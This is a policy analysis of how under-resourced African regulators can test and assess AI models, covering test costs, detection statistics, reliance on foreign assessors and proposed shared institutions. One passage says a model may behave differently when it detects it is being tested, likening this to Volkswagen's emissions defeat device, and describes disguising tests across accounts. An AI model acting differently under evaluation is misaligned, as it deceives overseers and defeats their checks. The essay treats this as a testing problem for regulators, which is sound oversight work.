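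The developer might also suspend an account that sends hundreds of requests for scam messages. To avoid this, a regulator could ask for written permission without saying when it will run the test. An essay for the American think tank Brookings cites Sienka Dounia, who works on AI alignment, as saying that independent researchers' requests for access to models can meet with scepticism. Developers might respond better to a letter from a central bank.

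If the model fails in Hausa, someone has to be able to respond. The developer may fix the fault after learning of it. Until then, the central bank could tell lenders not to use the model with Hausa-speaking customers, but fraudsters would keep using it. The data protection commission might not have jurisdiction, since a general scam message need not contain personal data.

A regulator is in a much stronger position when it tests a product that a licensed company sells. A bank supervisor can require a lender to provide a test account for its chatbot, and can order changes if the chatbot gives customers dangerous advice. The test account also lets the supervisor test the model together with the lender's filters and instructions, as customers use it.

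Kenya's AI Bill could create a regulator with legal power but no technical skill. In TechTrendsKE's *Kenya Draws a Line Around AI Use but Not Around Its Value*, George Kamau warns that a regulator can gain authority faster than capacity, and that enforcement may then amount to checking paperwork. Staff would learn more about testing by running a first round of 300 prompts, even clumsily, than by reviewing more compliance forms.

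### What a clean result can miss

A test of this size is good at finding common failures and bad at finding rare ones.

| True failure rate | Chance that 300 prompts reveal at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% |
| 1 in 200 | 78% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% |

A chatbot that gives a dangerous dose once in 1,000 answers would probably pass the test, and then give one about 1,000 times in a million conversations. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 answers in each language, none with a dangerous dose. The computing would still cost only $150, but the grading would take 2,500 hours.

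Simple prompts also reveal little about hidden abilities, because they involve almost no elicitation. When a model fails a test, a small team should report that it did not do the task under the test conditions, and should be very reluctant to report that it can't. For hacking and biological weapons, the team would do better to rely on specialists.

The model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Three hundred neatly written scam requests from one account in one afternoon don't look much like ordinary use. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised a laboratory emissions test and cut pollution only during the test, and researchers uncovered the problem by measuring the exhaust on the road. A regulator can do something similar by spreading its requests over several accounts, placing them inside ordinary conversations and comparing the results with complaints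 from real users. This makes the model less likely to detect the test but doesn't rule it out.

Even a careful black-box tester cannot test a model before its release, and the results no longer apply once the developer changes the model or its filters.

A test that finds a failure is much stronger evidence than a test that finds none. If a model writes even one convincing scam message in Hausa, that proves its safeguards can fail in that language, whatever average score the developer has published. Small regulators are therefore better placed to disprove a safety claim than to confirm one, and disproving one is often enough to justify asking the developer for its own results.

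### Testing models that anyone can download

Open-weight models remove several obstacles to testing. A regulator can keep an unchanging copy, so if it repeats a test a year later, it knows that any difference in the results comes from the test and not the model. The developer can't see the prompts or cut off access. A skilled team can also train the model further to draw out hidden abilities.

Local testing may be most useful for small open-weight models. The two that AfriGuard covered were much less safe in African languages, and the developer of such a model may have no particular interest in how well it works in Wolof. If a health ministry found a dangerous fault, it could tell clinics to use something else.

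However, few people have the equipment. In a survey of data scientists on Zindi, an African competition platform, 1 per cent had their own graphics processors (the chips that run AI models) on site and 4 per cent paid for them in the cloud, Brookings reports. The other 95 per cent used ordinary laptops or free services with tight limits. The essay also puts the price of one Nvidia A100 chip at 75 per cent of GDP per head in Kenya. That would be less than $2,000, but new A100s have sold for around $10,000, so they are probably even less affordable for individuals than the essay suggests. A regulator has more money to spend, as the ODPC's equipment spending shows. It will find hiring harder, because few local applicants will have had much practice with the chips.

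Saving money on hardware can also distort test results. Ireri and colleagues recommend quantisation, which stores each parameter less precisely so that a large model fits on a cheaper machine. The compressed model may behave slightly differently from the original, so the regulator should test the version that clinics or companies use.

Open-weight testing gives only indirect evidence about closed models. A good result for Gemma doesn't show how ChatGPT behaves, because the two have different training and filters. The best open-weight models are also some months behind the best closed ones. Testing also depends on developers continuing to publish weights. Brookings notes that developers alone decide what to share, and that OpenAI and later the French company Mistral became less open. If developers stopped publishing, copies already downloaded would remain, but they would soon be out of date.

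### Borrowed experts and corporate capture

The test in five languages takes about 13 weeks of one person's time, split among many people, so it suits borrowed staff. A university could lend a lecturer for a month, or a bank a fraud analyst, as long as the analyst didn't grade the bank's own product. Regulators can also teach one another. Nigeria's commission hosted officials from six other African authorities, including those of Botswana and Sierra Leone, to show them how it works.

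Regulators could also draw on private firms. By 2025 Nigeria had licensed 306 of them to help organisations comply with data protection law and file their audits, and some could learn to test AI products. But a firm paid by the company it checks has a reason to be lenient. Cost is also a problem. Kenya's ODPC narrowly missed its audit target for 2024/25, and said this was because some private organisations couldn't afford its accredited auditors.

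Qualified people are scarce even for ordinary data protection work. According to allAfrica, Vincent Olatunji, who heads Nigeria's data protection commission, said that more than 500,000 organisations in the country need a data protection officer but only about 10,000 people are certified.

AI companies offer to help. Ireri and colleagues suggest that African researchers apply for computing grants from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and OpenAI opened an academy at the University of Lagos in October 2025. Critics see a risk that such help leads to corporate capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Even without bribery, officials may hesitate to offend a donor, hope for a job at the company, or learn to see the subject as their trainers do.

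The Pan African Review's *Corporate Interests Must Not Co-Opt Africa’s AI Moment* argues that the companies providing free computing and training also lobby against meaningful regulation. It cites Brazil, where lobbying by OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Google led the government to take content recommendation algorithms off its high-risk list. When the author raised the subject at a conference in Morocco, an employee of an American chip company replied by listing the company's projects in Africa.

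A better reply is that the people who build frontier models understand them best, and a regulator that refuses all contact with them may stay ignorant for years. Accepting a training course also doesn't prove that a regulator has become lenient. The Pan African Review article acknowledges that foreign partnerships can help fill gaps, and calls for safeguards such as public disclosure of the terms, dedicated public funding and salaries competitive with industry's.

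Kenya's case shows how the form of a regulator's funding matters. The data commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, put the cost of her office's 2025–2029 plan at 12.64 billion shillings and said the office would look to "sector and industry players" to help cover the shortfall, according to Kenya News Agency (2025). The plan's average yearly cost is nearly three times the office's 2024/25 budget, so the shortfall could be large. An office that hopes for money from companies has a reason to avoid offending them even before it receives any.

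Meta is supporting a two-year programme with the Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC) under a court-approved settlement of the commission's case against it. ITWeb Africa's *Meta backs NDPC in landmark privacy initiative* presents this as a regulator compelling a company to invest in protecting its users. A commission spokesperson told The Guardian Nigeria that the programme includes training for data protection officers. A company can't easily stop paying money it owes after an unwelcome decision, so this funding is safer than a donation. Still, the programme's official name begins with "Meta-Supported", and the commission might find it awkward to open a new case against its partner halfway through.

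The cost table suggests that a regulator should pay for its own computing and graders but accept technical teaching from developers. Computing credits are the easiest help for a company to give, but they are the least useful to a regulator that needs only $15 worth of answers. The money for graders should come from public funds or fees set by law. Technical teaching is scarcer, and the regulator should preferably accept it from several competing developers and publish the terms.

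Public donors could pay for more of this testing. The Lawyers Hub and the French development agency have proposed a $200 million fund over five years for AI governance capacity in Africa, iAfrica reports. If 54 countries shared it equally instead of pooling it in a common laboratory, each would get about $740,000 a year, enough for more than 90 tests like the Nigerian one. But donors have interests too, and an article in the Pan African Review raises concerns about the influence of foreign aid agencies as well as companies.

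### Thirty references

A much simpler check, confirming that cited sources exist, would have caught the problem in South Africa's draft AI policy. The government withdrew the draft in April 2026 because it cited academic and legal sources that an AI system had invented. By the law firm's count, at least a tenth of the academic references were fictitious.

Suppose that an official had picked 30 of those references at random and looked them up. If a tenth of the list was fictitious, the chance of finding only real ones would have been at most about 4 per cent:

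0.9³⁰ ≈ 4.2%

With perhaps an afternoon's work, the official would have had at least a 96 per cent chance of catching the problem. The job required someone who was assigned to check and had the authority to stop publication, but no graphics processors or AI engineers.

The Lawyers Hub and the French agency concluded that governments should verify their own policies as strictly as they expect companies to verify AI systems. A small testing team should check its own work just as strictly, since it will probably use AI to translate prompts and summarise long system cards. Before the team sends a finding to a developer or a bank, someone should open the original document and check that the cited passage is there.

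## Relying on another country's assessment

A regulator that can't examine a model before its release may be able to use the work of one that can. Aviation authorities do this routinely. For example, the Ethiopian Civil Aviation Authority must accept an airliner's type certificate, which approves its design, before the plane can fly for an Ethiopian airline, but the authority doesn't have to examine the design itself. A regulator in Malawi could in principle treat a British or European assessment of a frontier model the same way.

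The World Health Organization (WHO) encourages medicines regulators to rely on other authorities' assessments. WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* defines reliance as giving "significant weight" to another authority's assessment while remaining responsible for the decision. Recognition goes further, because the regulator accepts the other authority's decision without doing its own assessment.

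### One examination, 54 decisions

Suppose that a thorough examination of a frontier model takes 3,000 hours, and that checking whether somebody else's examination applies locally takes 100. (These figures are invented.) If all 54 African countries did their own examinations, the work would add up to 162,000 hours. If they shared one, it would be:

3,000 + (54 × 100) = 8,400 hours

That is about 5 per cent of the work. The developer would also be more likely to answer technical questions if it received one set instead of 54. Most of the 54 countries could not do the full examination however much they spent, so without relying on another country's assessment they would usually have no examination.

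The countries would also share any mistake. If an examination catches a certain flaw 80 per cent of the time, there is a 20 per cent chance that all 54 countries miss it when they rely on the same one. With separate examinations, about 11 countries would miss it on average, but at least one would almost certainly catch it and could warn the rest. With two fully independent examinations, the chance that both miss the flaw is 4 per cent. Two or three examinations would therefore give most of the benefit of 54, provided that the examiners don't all use the same tests.

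Reliance also depends on five premises:

- The other authority examined the same product.
- It looked for the hazards that matter in the relying country.
- It was independent of the maker.
- It shares what it found.
- The relying country can act on the result.

### Europe's reviews of medicines for export

Since 2004 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has reviewed some medicines and vaccines meant for use outside the European Union, such as those against malaria and HIV. It applies the same standards as for products used in the EU, but weighs the benefits and risks for the people who will take the product.

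Regulators from those countries can take part as experts nominated by the WHO, according to the European Medicines Agency's *EMA procedural advice for medicinal products* (2025). They declare their interests and promise confidentiality. The company sends them the first two parts of its application, which in the standard format contain administrative papers and summaries. The full data are in later parts. The EMA's assessors finish their first reports by day 80, and the experts comment by day 100 and again on later drafts. The EMA's committee adopts its opinion by day 210, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions.

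The experts have no vote, but the opinion doesn't license the medicine. Each country's regulator still decides whether to allow it.

Focusing on the intended patients can change a regulator's conclusion. In July 2020 the EMA gave a favourable opinion on a vaginal ring that releases dapivirine, a drug that helps to prevent HIV, and Zimbabwe and South Africa later approved it. In December 2021 the developer withdrew its US application after the US regulator indicated that the data were unlikely to support approval there, where women had other options. If Zimbabwe had relied on the US regulator's view, it would have gone without a product that its own regulator approved.

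The European Medicines Agency's *Medicines for use outside the European Union* reports that the agency issued 12 favourable opinions between 2004 and 2020, which led to 142 authorisations in 91 countries, or about 12 per opinion on average. Of 138 approvals that followed ten of these opinions, 75 were in Africa. But the agency issued fewer than one opinion a year, and Citeline's *EMA Recharges Role In Non-EU Drug Approvals* reports that a review found flaws that made the procedure unattractive to many companies. The procedure is good evidence that countries where a medicine will be used can take part in a foreign review, but much weaker evidence that companies will volunteer for one.

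The EMA publishes a report within two months of each opinion, after removing commercially confidential information. A regulator that wants the removed information may need the manufacturer's help. The WHO runs a related procedure for sharing assessments by well-resourced regulators, and manufacturers decide whether to make that sharing possible (WHO, 2018).

### What Ethiopia relied on

Many countries relied on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to assess the Boeing 737 MAX. In March 2017 the FAA certified the aircraft as a change to the existing 737, a 1960s design. The new version had software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in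 total.

Ethiopia was flying the same product that the FAA had certified, so the first premise held, but the premise of independence held less well. The FAA delegated part of the certification work to Boeing employees, and AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) describes "undue pressures" on them. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reports that Boeing also failed to brief regulators adequately about the flight control system, MCAS. An Ethiopian official who had read everything in the FAA's files would still have had an incomplete account of MCAS, because a regulator that relies on another regulator also lacks whatever the manufacturer did not tell that regulator.

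Both reports draw on the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. The experts found that the rule for modified aircraft worked for individual changes but did not deal adequately with their cumulative effects. They also asked whether poor communication was partly why nobody dealt with the consequences when MCAS grew from a "relatively benign system" into a much more aggressive one. They warned that an aircraft can comply with every rule and still be unsafe. The team included Indonesia's authority but no African authority.

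The FAA was also slow to share what it knew. In December 2018, between the two crashes, its analysts estimated that the 737 MAX might have about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the public learned of the estimate a year later.

Countries that had relied on the FAA's assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX could at least stop doing so. Ethiopia grounded its own fleet, China stopped its airlines from flying the aircraft the day after the Ethiopian Airlines crash, and the FAA followed two days later. The FAA cleared the aircraft to return in November 2020, but Ethiopian Airlines waited until February 2022, by which time European regulators had done their own review. Waiting for a second opinion requires little testing, so even a country with no aircraft engineers can do it.

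Ethiopia also led the accident investigation, but relied on a French laboratory to read the flight recorders under Ethiopian supervision, according to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). The recorded data did not directly show when MCAS was active, so the investigators had to infer it from the flap position, the autopilot and the tail movement. An African regulator investigating an AI failure would have a similar problem if the developer's logs did not record which safeguard was running.

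Ethiopia's final report left out the American investigators' comments, so the NTSB (2022), the US accident investigation agency, published them itself. The Americans agreed that MCAS was part of the cause but thought the report gave too little weight to the crew's actions. Each country had a national company to protect, which is a reason to read both versions.

### Syrup that nobody tested

In the summer of 2022, doctors in The Gambia noticed that young children were dying of kidney failure. About 70 died. That October the WHO issued an alert about four cough and cold syrups made by an Indian company, Maiden Pharmaceuticals. Laboratories had found the toxic solvents diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol in the syrups. The Gambia had no laboratory that could test medicines, so the samples were sent abroad.

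Maiden had an Indian licence to make the syrups for export but not to sell them in India. India's health ministry said that importing countries usually test such products before releasing them for use. The Gambia could not test them, and a Gambian inquiry later found that the importer had not registered the syrups with the country's medicines agency, although the law required it. Neither country had tested the syrups when The Gambia let them in.

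A product can therefore have a licence without having been assessed. To help tell the difference, an importing country can use a WHO certification scheme that dates from 1969 to ask the exporter's regulator whether the product is on sale in the exporting country. If it is not, the product may still be good, since the EMA reviews some medicines that are only for export, but the importer has reason to ask who examined it.

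India's drug regulator later tested samples it had taken from the factory and reported that they contained neither solvent. This conflicts with the WHO's findings and is a reason for a regulator to want tests of the goods that arrived.

From July 2023, The Gambia required medicines from India to pass inspection and laboratory tests before shipment. By making the tests a condition of entry, one of the smallest countries in Africa got results without building a laboratory. Chatbots, however, reach users online, without a physical shipment that can be held until it is certified.

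### Which AI assessments exist

Several bodies examine frontier models, but most only advise, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the institutions needed for independent assessment as still "embryonic".

| Assessor | What outsiders can read | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Selected findings, such as those on Mythos Preview | None |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Some evaluations, including one of DeepSeek | None directly |
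| EU AI Office | Little about individual models | Can enforce the AI Act, but doesn't approve releases |
| China's internet regulator | The names of registered services | Registration comes before a public launch in China |
| METR | Reviews, some of them heavily redacted | None |

China's system comes closest to a licence. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first assess its safety and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The assessment covers some of a Kenyan regulator's likely concerns, such as discrimination and privacy, but it also tests whether the chatbot censors political content that the Communist Party objects to. Registration also applies to the service as offered in China, including its filters, which a Kenyan company would not get by downloading the same model's weights.

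The American body is independent of OpenAI and Anthropic but may still favour American industry, since its tasks have, from June 2025, included guarding American technology against foreign regulation that it considers burdensome. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models were less secure than American ones. That may well be true, and the published methods help readers judge this. But a regulator in Nairobi would want a second source before steering government buyers from a Chinese supplier to an American one.

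Results on hacking carry over to other countries better than results on scams in Bemba, so a regulator might rely on Britain for the hacking tests and do the scam tests itself. Adapting a foreign test can be slow. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, Dias's policy brief for the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes how evaluators adapted a standard test of social bias for India because it had nothing on caste. Before running the experiment, they checked the questions by hand, rewrote some, had people review them for local relevance, translated them into seven languages, checked the translations and developed new measures.

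Access is the hardest condition to meet, because the British institute's agreements with developers limit what it can pass on. For medicines, the WHO suggests asking the manufacturer for a foreign regulator's unpublished report first, and approaching the regulator if that fails. A health ministry that is about to buy a model could likewise ask the developer for the British institute's findings on the version for sale. If the developer had the findings and refused to share them, the ministry could take the refusal into account when deciding whether to buy. A contract might prevent the developer from sharing them, but the developer could say so and ask the institute for permission.

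### Article 78

The EU's AI Act offers another possible route to unpublished material. Article 78 mostly requires authorities to protect confidential information, but its fifth paragraph lets the European Commission and EU member states exchange such information with regulators in other countries "where necessary" and in line with trade agreements. Those countries must have agreed confidentiality arrangements that guarantee adequate protection. Other articles apply the same confidentiality rules to the documentation for general-purpose models, so the power covers the kind of file that a regulator in Accra would want.

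However, it doesn't give that regulator a right to the file. The Commission "may" exchange information, and the text doesn't define when an exchange is necessary. *Recital 167*, on the European Commission's website, gives the Act's official explanation of its confidentiality rules and doesn't mention regulators outside the EU. The word "exchange" may also mean that the Commission expects something in return, such as reports of fraud or of failures in languages the AI Office can't test.

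Ghana would also need an authority that counts as a regulator and can protect confidential information. Its central bank is probably the best candidate, because bank supervisors already exchange such information with their counterparts abroad.

Developers supply documentation on request, so the European Commission may not have a complete file on every model to share. It should have safety reports on many models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code under which they send its AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models. A request for the evaluation section of one report would be much easier to grant than a request for everything about a company.

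A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that companies can obstruct even European authorities by claiming, with little need for proof, that the requested material is a trade secret. This claim seems too strong for general-purpose models, since the European Commission can fine a developer that ignores a valid request for information. But a dispute over trade secrets could easily last longer than the model stays on sale.

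Article 78 has applied since August 2025. There appears to be no public record of the Commission using it to send a developer's file to an African regulator, or agreeing an arrangement to do so. The Commission set a precedent in another field in 2018, when it signed an arrangement with Canada to exchange information about dangerous consumer products. An African government that wanted a similar arrangement for AI would have to ask for it, and would do better to ask before it needed a particular file.

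### An AI version of the medicines procedure

Suppose Rwanda, Kenya and Tanzania want to know whether a model is safe enough to advise nurses on drug doses in clinics with no doctor. An AI version of the European procedure could start from that use, just as the EMA starts from the intended patients. The developer would apply, and an institute with pre-release access to the model would test it together with experts from the three countries.

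Those experts should join before day 100. By the time they read a draft report, it is too late to add a test in Kinyarwanda. The EMA partly solves this by letting regulators from target countries join its scientific advice to companies while a medicine is still in development. For AI, the experts could comment on the test plan and supply some of the test cases. They should also see the failed runs, not just a summary.

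The institute would then publish an opinion that named the version, the use, the languages and the conditions, such as a nurse checking every dose. Each country would decide for itself. The developer would have to report serious failures and later changes, as the holder of an EMA opinion does.

No organisation currently has the job of running such a scheme. The EMA acts under an article of EU law written for medicines used outside the Union, and the AI Office has no equivalent. Britain's AI Security Institute could do it by agreement, if the British government were willing to fund assessments of systems used in Rwandan clinics. Some organisation would also have to nominate the experts, as the WHO does for the EMA.

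Developers would need a reason to apply. A drug company wants the EMA's opinion because it can't sell a medicine until national regulators register it, and the opinion makes registration easier. But an AI developer can already sell a chatbot in Kigali. A similar opinion on an AI model would be valuable to its developer only if health ministries considered it when approving models for clinics, or if donors required it before paying for a model.

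The timetable would have to be much shorter. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and its successor in November. A 210-day review starting on the day of release would have ended after the successor came out, and a review on the EMA's accelerated 150-day timetable would have ended at about the time it came out. The test of 300 prompts in five languages could take a week. A review combining such tests with an institute's existing results might take a month, if the experts had written their cases in advance.

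### Models that change

The WHO insists that a regulator check "sameness" at every level of reliance, meaning that the product on sale must be essentially the one the other authority assessed. For a medicine, this means the same ingredients, strength and manufacturing process. For an open-weight model, the check is exact and takes minutes, because software can compute a short fingerprint of the file, and the fingerprint changes if anyone alters a single parameter.

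With a closed model, a regulator can only check statistically whether the version on sale is the one that was assessed. Suppose the British institute found 30 unacceptable answers to 300 prompts, and shared the prompts, settings and marking rules with a regulator in Lusaka. The regulator sends the same prompts to the version on sale in Zambia. If 33 answers are unacceptable, the two versions may well be the same. If 60 are, a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times, and the regulator should ask the developer what has changed. A match is only weak reassurance, because two versions can behave alike on scam messages and differ on hacking.

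If a model changes every month and each change needs a full new review, sharing assessments saves regulators little work. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2026) extends reliance to changes after approval, so a regulator can also rely on the original assessor's review of an update. The US Food and Drug Administration goes further for medical devices that use AI. It lets a maker describe future changes and how it will test them, and approves this plan along with the device. An assessor's opinion on a frontier model could similarly remain valid after small updates that pass agreed tests, and lapse if the developer retrained the model or removed a filter.

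The 737 MAX shows the risk of that approach. Each update to an AI model might pass review even as the model became very different from the last version anyone had examined as a whole. A fixed expiry date, perhaps after six months, would require someone to reassess the whole model.

### Dependence and withdrawal

A regulator that always uses foreign conclusions may never learn to question them. The WHO says reliance should free staff for work that only they can do, such as monitoring harm in their own country, and should not be an excuse to cut the budget. The European Medicines Agency's *Understanding EU-M4all* (2025) lists capacity-building for regulators in the target countries among the procedure's benefits. That seems right if officials take part in the review, but an official who only receives the finished report probably learns much less.

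Reliance can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If Zambia relies on Kenya, and Kenya relied on Britain, a minister in Lusaka may hear that three countries have approved a model when only one has tested it. The WHO recommends relying on the original assessment where possible. A regulator should at least publish whose tests it relied on, so that the next country doesn't count them twice.

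The foreign assessor may also lose interest. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias. A regulator that had counted on British tests for bias in credit decisions would have had to find another source. The United States left the WHO in January 2026, and no African government had a say in either decision.

Using assessors from more than one government reduces this risk, though few governments have an assessor. A regulator can also keep its own copies of the prompts, results and marking rules it receives, so that it still has the past work if an assessor withdraws and updates stop. Approval for a clinic to use a model should say what happens if nobody renews the assessment. If the model is open-weight, the clinic could keep using the tested version while the health ministry looks for another assessor. The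 developer of a closed model decides how long the tested version remains available, so the ministry should have a minimum period of availability written into the contract before the clinic starts using it.

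## Shared African institutions and collective bargaining

African countries could also build a shared assessor of their own. It could test models in Swahili or on mobile-money fraud without waiting for a British institute to do so. Researchers have published several designs for such a body since 2025. They describe in some detail what it would study, but give much less detail about who would pay for it or why a developer would disclose anything to it.

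### Four proposals

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) sets out the fullest plan, which has five parts: a policy approach based on human rights, an African AI Safety Institute, public education about AI, an early-warning system for AI-generated disinformation with benchmarks in more than 25 African languages, and an annual African Union forum on AI safety. The institute would test locally developed models, study risks in the region and help regulators build their skills. It would also try to get enough computing power to evaluate frontier models.

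As evidence of need, Segun and colleagues report that only 11 of the 41 African countries in the Global Index on Responsible AI (26.8 per cent) showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. The bar was low, since a country counted if the index found a government framework, a government action or an initiative by someone outside government. One active charity could be enough. Only Kenya had all three, and part of its evidence was a passage in a digital master plan calling for a future AI strategy. The data run only from November 2021 to November 2023, so the figure is a reasonable baseline for 2023 but does not describe 2026 well. It misses the African Union's AI strategy and South Africa's 2024 policy framework.

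Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) proposed a faster approach in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, a brief for Brookings. They recommended that the Africa AI Council, which the Kigali declaration had promised, immediately convene a temporary working group of existing African experts. The group would advise the Council, represent it abroad and help set up a permanent regional task force, which would check that models in use meet its safety standards. National units could develop in the meantime. Wiaterek and Abungu also co-wrote the paper by Segun and colleagues, so the two proposals for pooling are not independent.

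Orembo proposes a regional institute under the African Union, because most of the 54 countries could not feasibly build a sophisticated one of their own. It would include civil society groups, because they often hear about harm before it is officially reported. This fits Orembo's concern with how institutions use AI, and such an institute would probably spend more time on welfare systems than on hacking.

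The Lawyers Hub and the French development agency proposed a $200 million fund for governance capacity, not a laboratory.

| Proposal | Who would run it | Who would pay | Access it would need | Gaps it could narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African AI Safety Institute (Segun and colleagues) | A new continental institute with no named host | No budget; the plan looks to companies and non-profits for funding | Black-box access and computing power; more for hidden abilities | Expertise, local knowledge, some shared ignorance |
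| Working group, then task force (Wiaterek and colleagues) | Africa AI Council | Not stated | Black-box access, plus a seat in international forums | Expertise, local knowledge |
| Regional institute (Orembo) | African Union | Not stated | Black-box access, and access to the deployers' systems | Local knowledge, expertise |
| Capacity fund (iAfrica) | Not stated | Not stated | None | Expertise |

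None of the four would by itself give anyone a developer's failed test runs. Wiaterek and colleagues come closest to addressing this when they argue that taking part in the network of AI safety institutes is essential for getting risk information that nobody would otherwise share. Kenya's experience suggests this is too optimistic, since it has a seat in the network but did not get access to unreleased models through it.

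The proposals look much stronger on expertise and local knowledge, and the cost of a useful start is low. The test of 300 scam requests in five languages cost about $7,900. On the same assumptions, a version in 25 languages would cost:

$1,125 (writing) + $18,000 (adapting) + $75 (answers) + $18,750 (grading) = $37,950

Repeating the test on another model would cost $18,825, which covers only new answers and grading. If a shared institute tested 60 models a year, the whole programme would cost about $1.15 million. If African countries pooled the proposed fund, it would provide $40 million a year, slightly more than the $36.5 million Canada allocated to its institute in 2025, by Dias's figures.

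Regulators in countries with a common language could also share results. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda could all use one set of Swahili results, and Nigeria and Niger could share results in Hausa. The scams would still need local versions, because a message that imitates a Kenyan mobile-money service may not fool people in Tanzania.

### Data that can't cross a border

A shared laboratory may have trouble moving evidence across borders, because many African data protection laws restrict sending personal data abroad. Dias reports that AICE Africa, an AI research organisation based in Kenya, had to use federated learning, which leaves the data on local devices, and blockchain encryption to assess AI safety within these laws. Both are expensive and difficult. Anonymising the data would have cost a fraction as much and, in Dias's view, could have protected people equally well.

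Invented scam requests avoid this problem because they contain nobody's personal data, but much of the local knowledge is in real complaints, medical notes and fraud reports, which do. African data protection authorities could agree on a common procedure for sending anonymised cases to a shared laboratory. They have the power to interpret their own laws, and agreeing on a procedure would cost less than new encryption.

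The US Electronic Communications Privacy Act is another obstacle. Dias notes that it stops US companies from giving foreign authorities the contents of users' communications, even in anonymised form, unless a mutual legal assistance treaty or a special agreement applies. Only a few African countries, including Nigeria and South Africa, have such a treaty with the United States, and a continental institute would have none. An institute that wanted to know how fraudsters were using a chatbot should therefore ask the developer for counts and descriptions of incidents rather than transcripts.

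### What exists already

Kenya belongs to the international network and has contributed to joint tests. Its Communications Authority also has a regulatory sandbox where companies can try out AI applications under supervision. But Segun and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that they knew of no dedicated AI safety institute in any African country, so they evidently did not count the Kenyan team as one.

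They also did not count the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which the University of Cape Town had announced that April with Canadian and British money. The hub gives the continent a group of researchers on the subject whom a small regulator could ask for help. But as a university centre, it can't compel a company to answer a letter, and there appears to be no public record of a developer giving it a model before release.

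The newest body is the AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence, launched in Eswatini on 27 October 2026. AICE Africa and the Eswatini Standards Authority run it jointly, with the authority providing leadership and AICE Africa doing the technical work. According to The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, the centre will train standards officers, auditors and regulators. The laboratory that would evaluate AI systems is still a proposal, as is the baseline report on African AI standards that it is supposed to produce. The partners plan a summit in Mbabane in July 2027.

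Training could start well before the laboratory exists, so the centre may narrow the expertise gap fairly soon, depending on what it teaches. One of its reference points is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An auditor can certify that a bank has assigned responsibilities, assessed its risks and kept records without testing how the bank's chatbot answers questions in Siswati. This certification is useful, but regulators shouldn't mistake it for a safety test.

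The digital alliance Smart Africa initiated the Africa AI Council. In a statement reported by allAfrica in July 2026, Smart Africa described the Council as established under the continent's ICT ministers. There is no public sign that the Council has convened the safety working group that Wiaterek and colleagues recommended.

The Council's published plans are mostly about investment. THD's *Afrique : un fonds de 2,5 milliards de dollars envisagé*, an article on a Tunisian technology site, describes a proposed $2.5 billion AI Fund for Africa, but the four instruments it lists add up to $1 billion: $500 million to invest in specialised funds, $200 million for co-investment, $200 million for innovation challenges and $100 million for technical assistance. None is specifically for testing. Wiaterek and colleagues had predicted that the Council would avoid regulation-heavy positions. A body whose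 main job is to attract AI companies may be a poor choice to examine them, unless its safety staff can publish findings without the approval of the people seeking investment.

On 1 December 2026, Smart Africa worked with the Digital Impact Alliance to launch another body, the AI Leaders Collective. It is meant to turn the continent's AI priorities into results, according to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026).

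### What developers promised in New Delhi

Developers have made some promises that could help without any new African institution. On 19 February 2026, at India's AI Impact Summit, the Indian technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced voluntary pledges by AI companies (Digital Watch, *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*, 2026). The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, along with the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. It lists no Chinese signatories, although African companies and universities can freely download Chinese open-weight models.

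The companies committed to publishing anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their AI systems, and to improving how they evaluate those systems across languages, cultures and local contexts. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) names policymakers and researchers as the intended readers of the usage information.

The usage figures could help a regulator decide what to test first if companies broke them down by country and subject. But their stated purpose, as quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, is to inform policy on "jobs, skills, productivity, and economic transformation". A company could keep the promise by publishing a chart of office work in sub-Saharan Africa as a whole. Anthropic started publishing usage estimates by country in September 2025,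 five months before the summit, so at least one signatory was already doing part of what it promised.

The language commitment is closer to safety, but vague. Kumar (2026), in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?*, describes it as joint work on flexible tools and benchmarks for under-represented languages and regions. Neither Kumar nor The Asia Group mentions a list of languages, a minimum score or a duty to publish results. A company could reasonably say it had met the commitment after evaluating how well its model translates Amharic, even if it never tested whether the model helps with fraud in Amharic.

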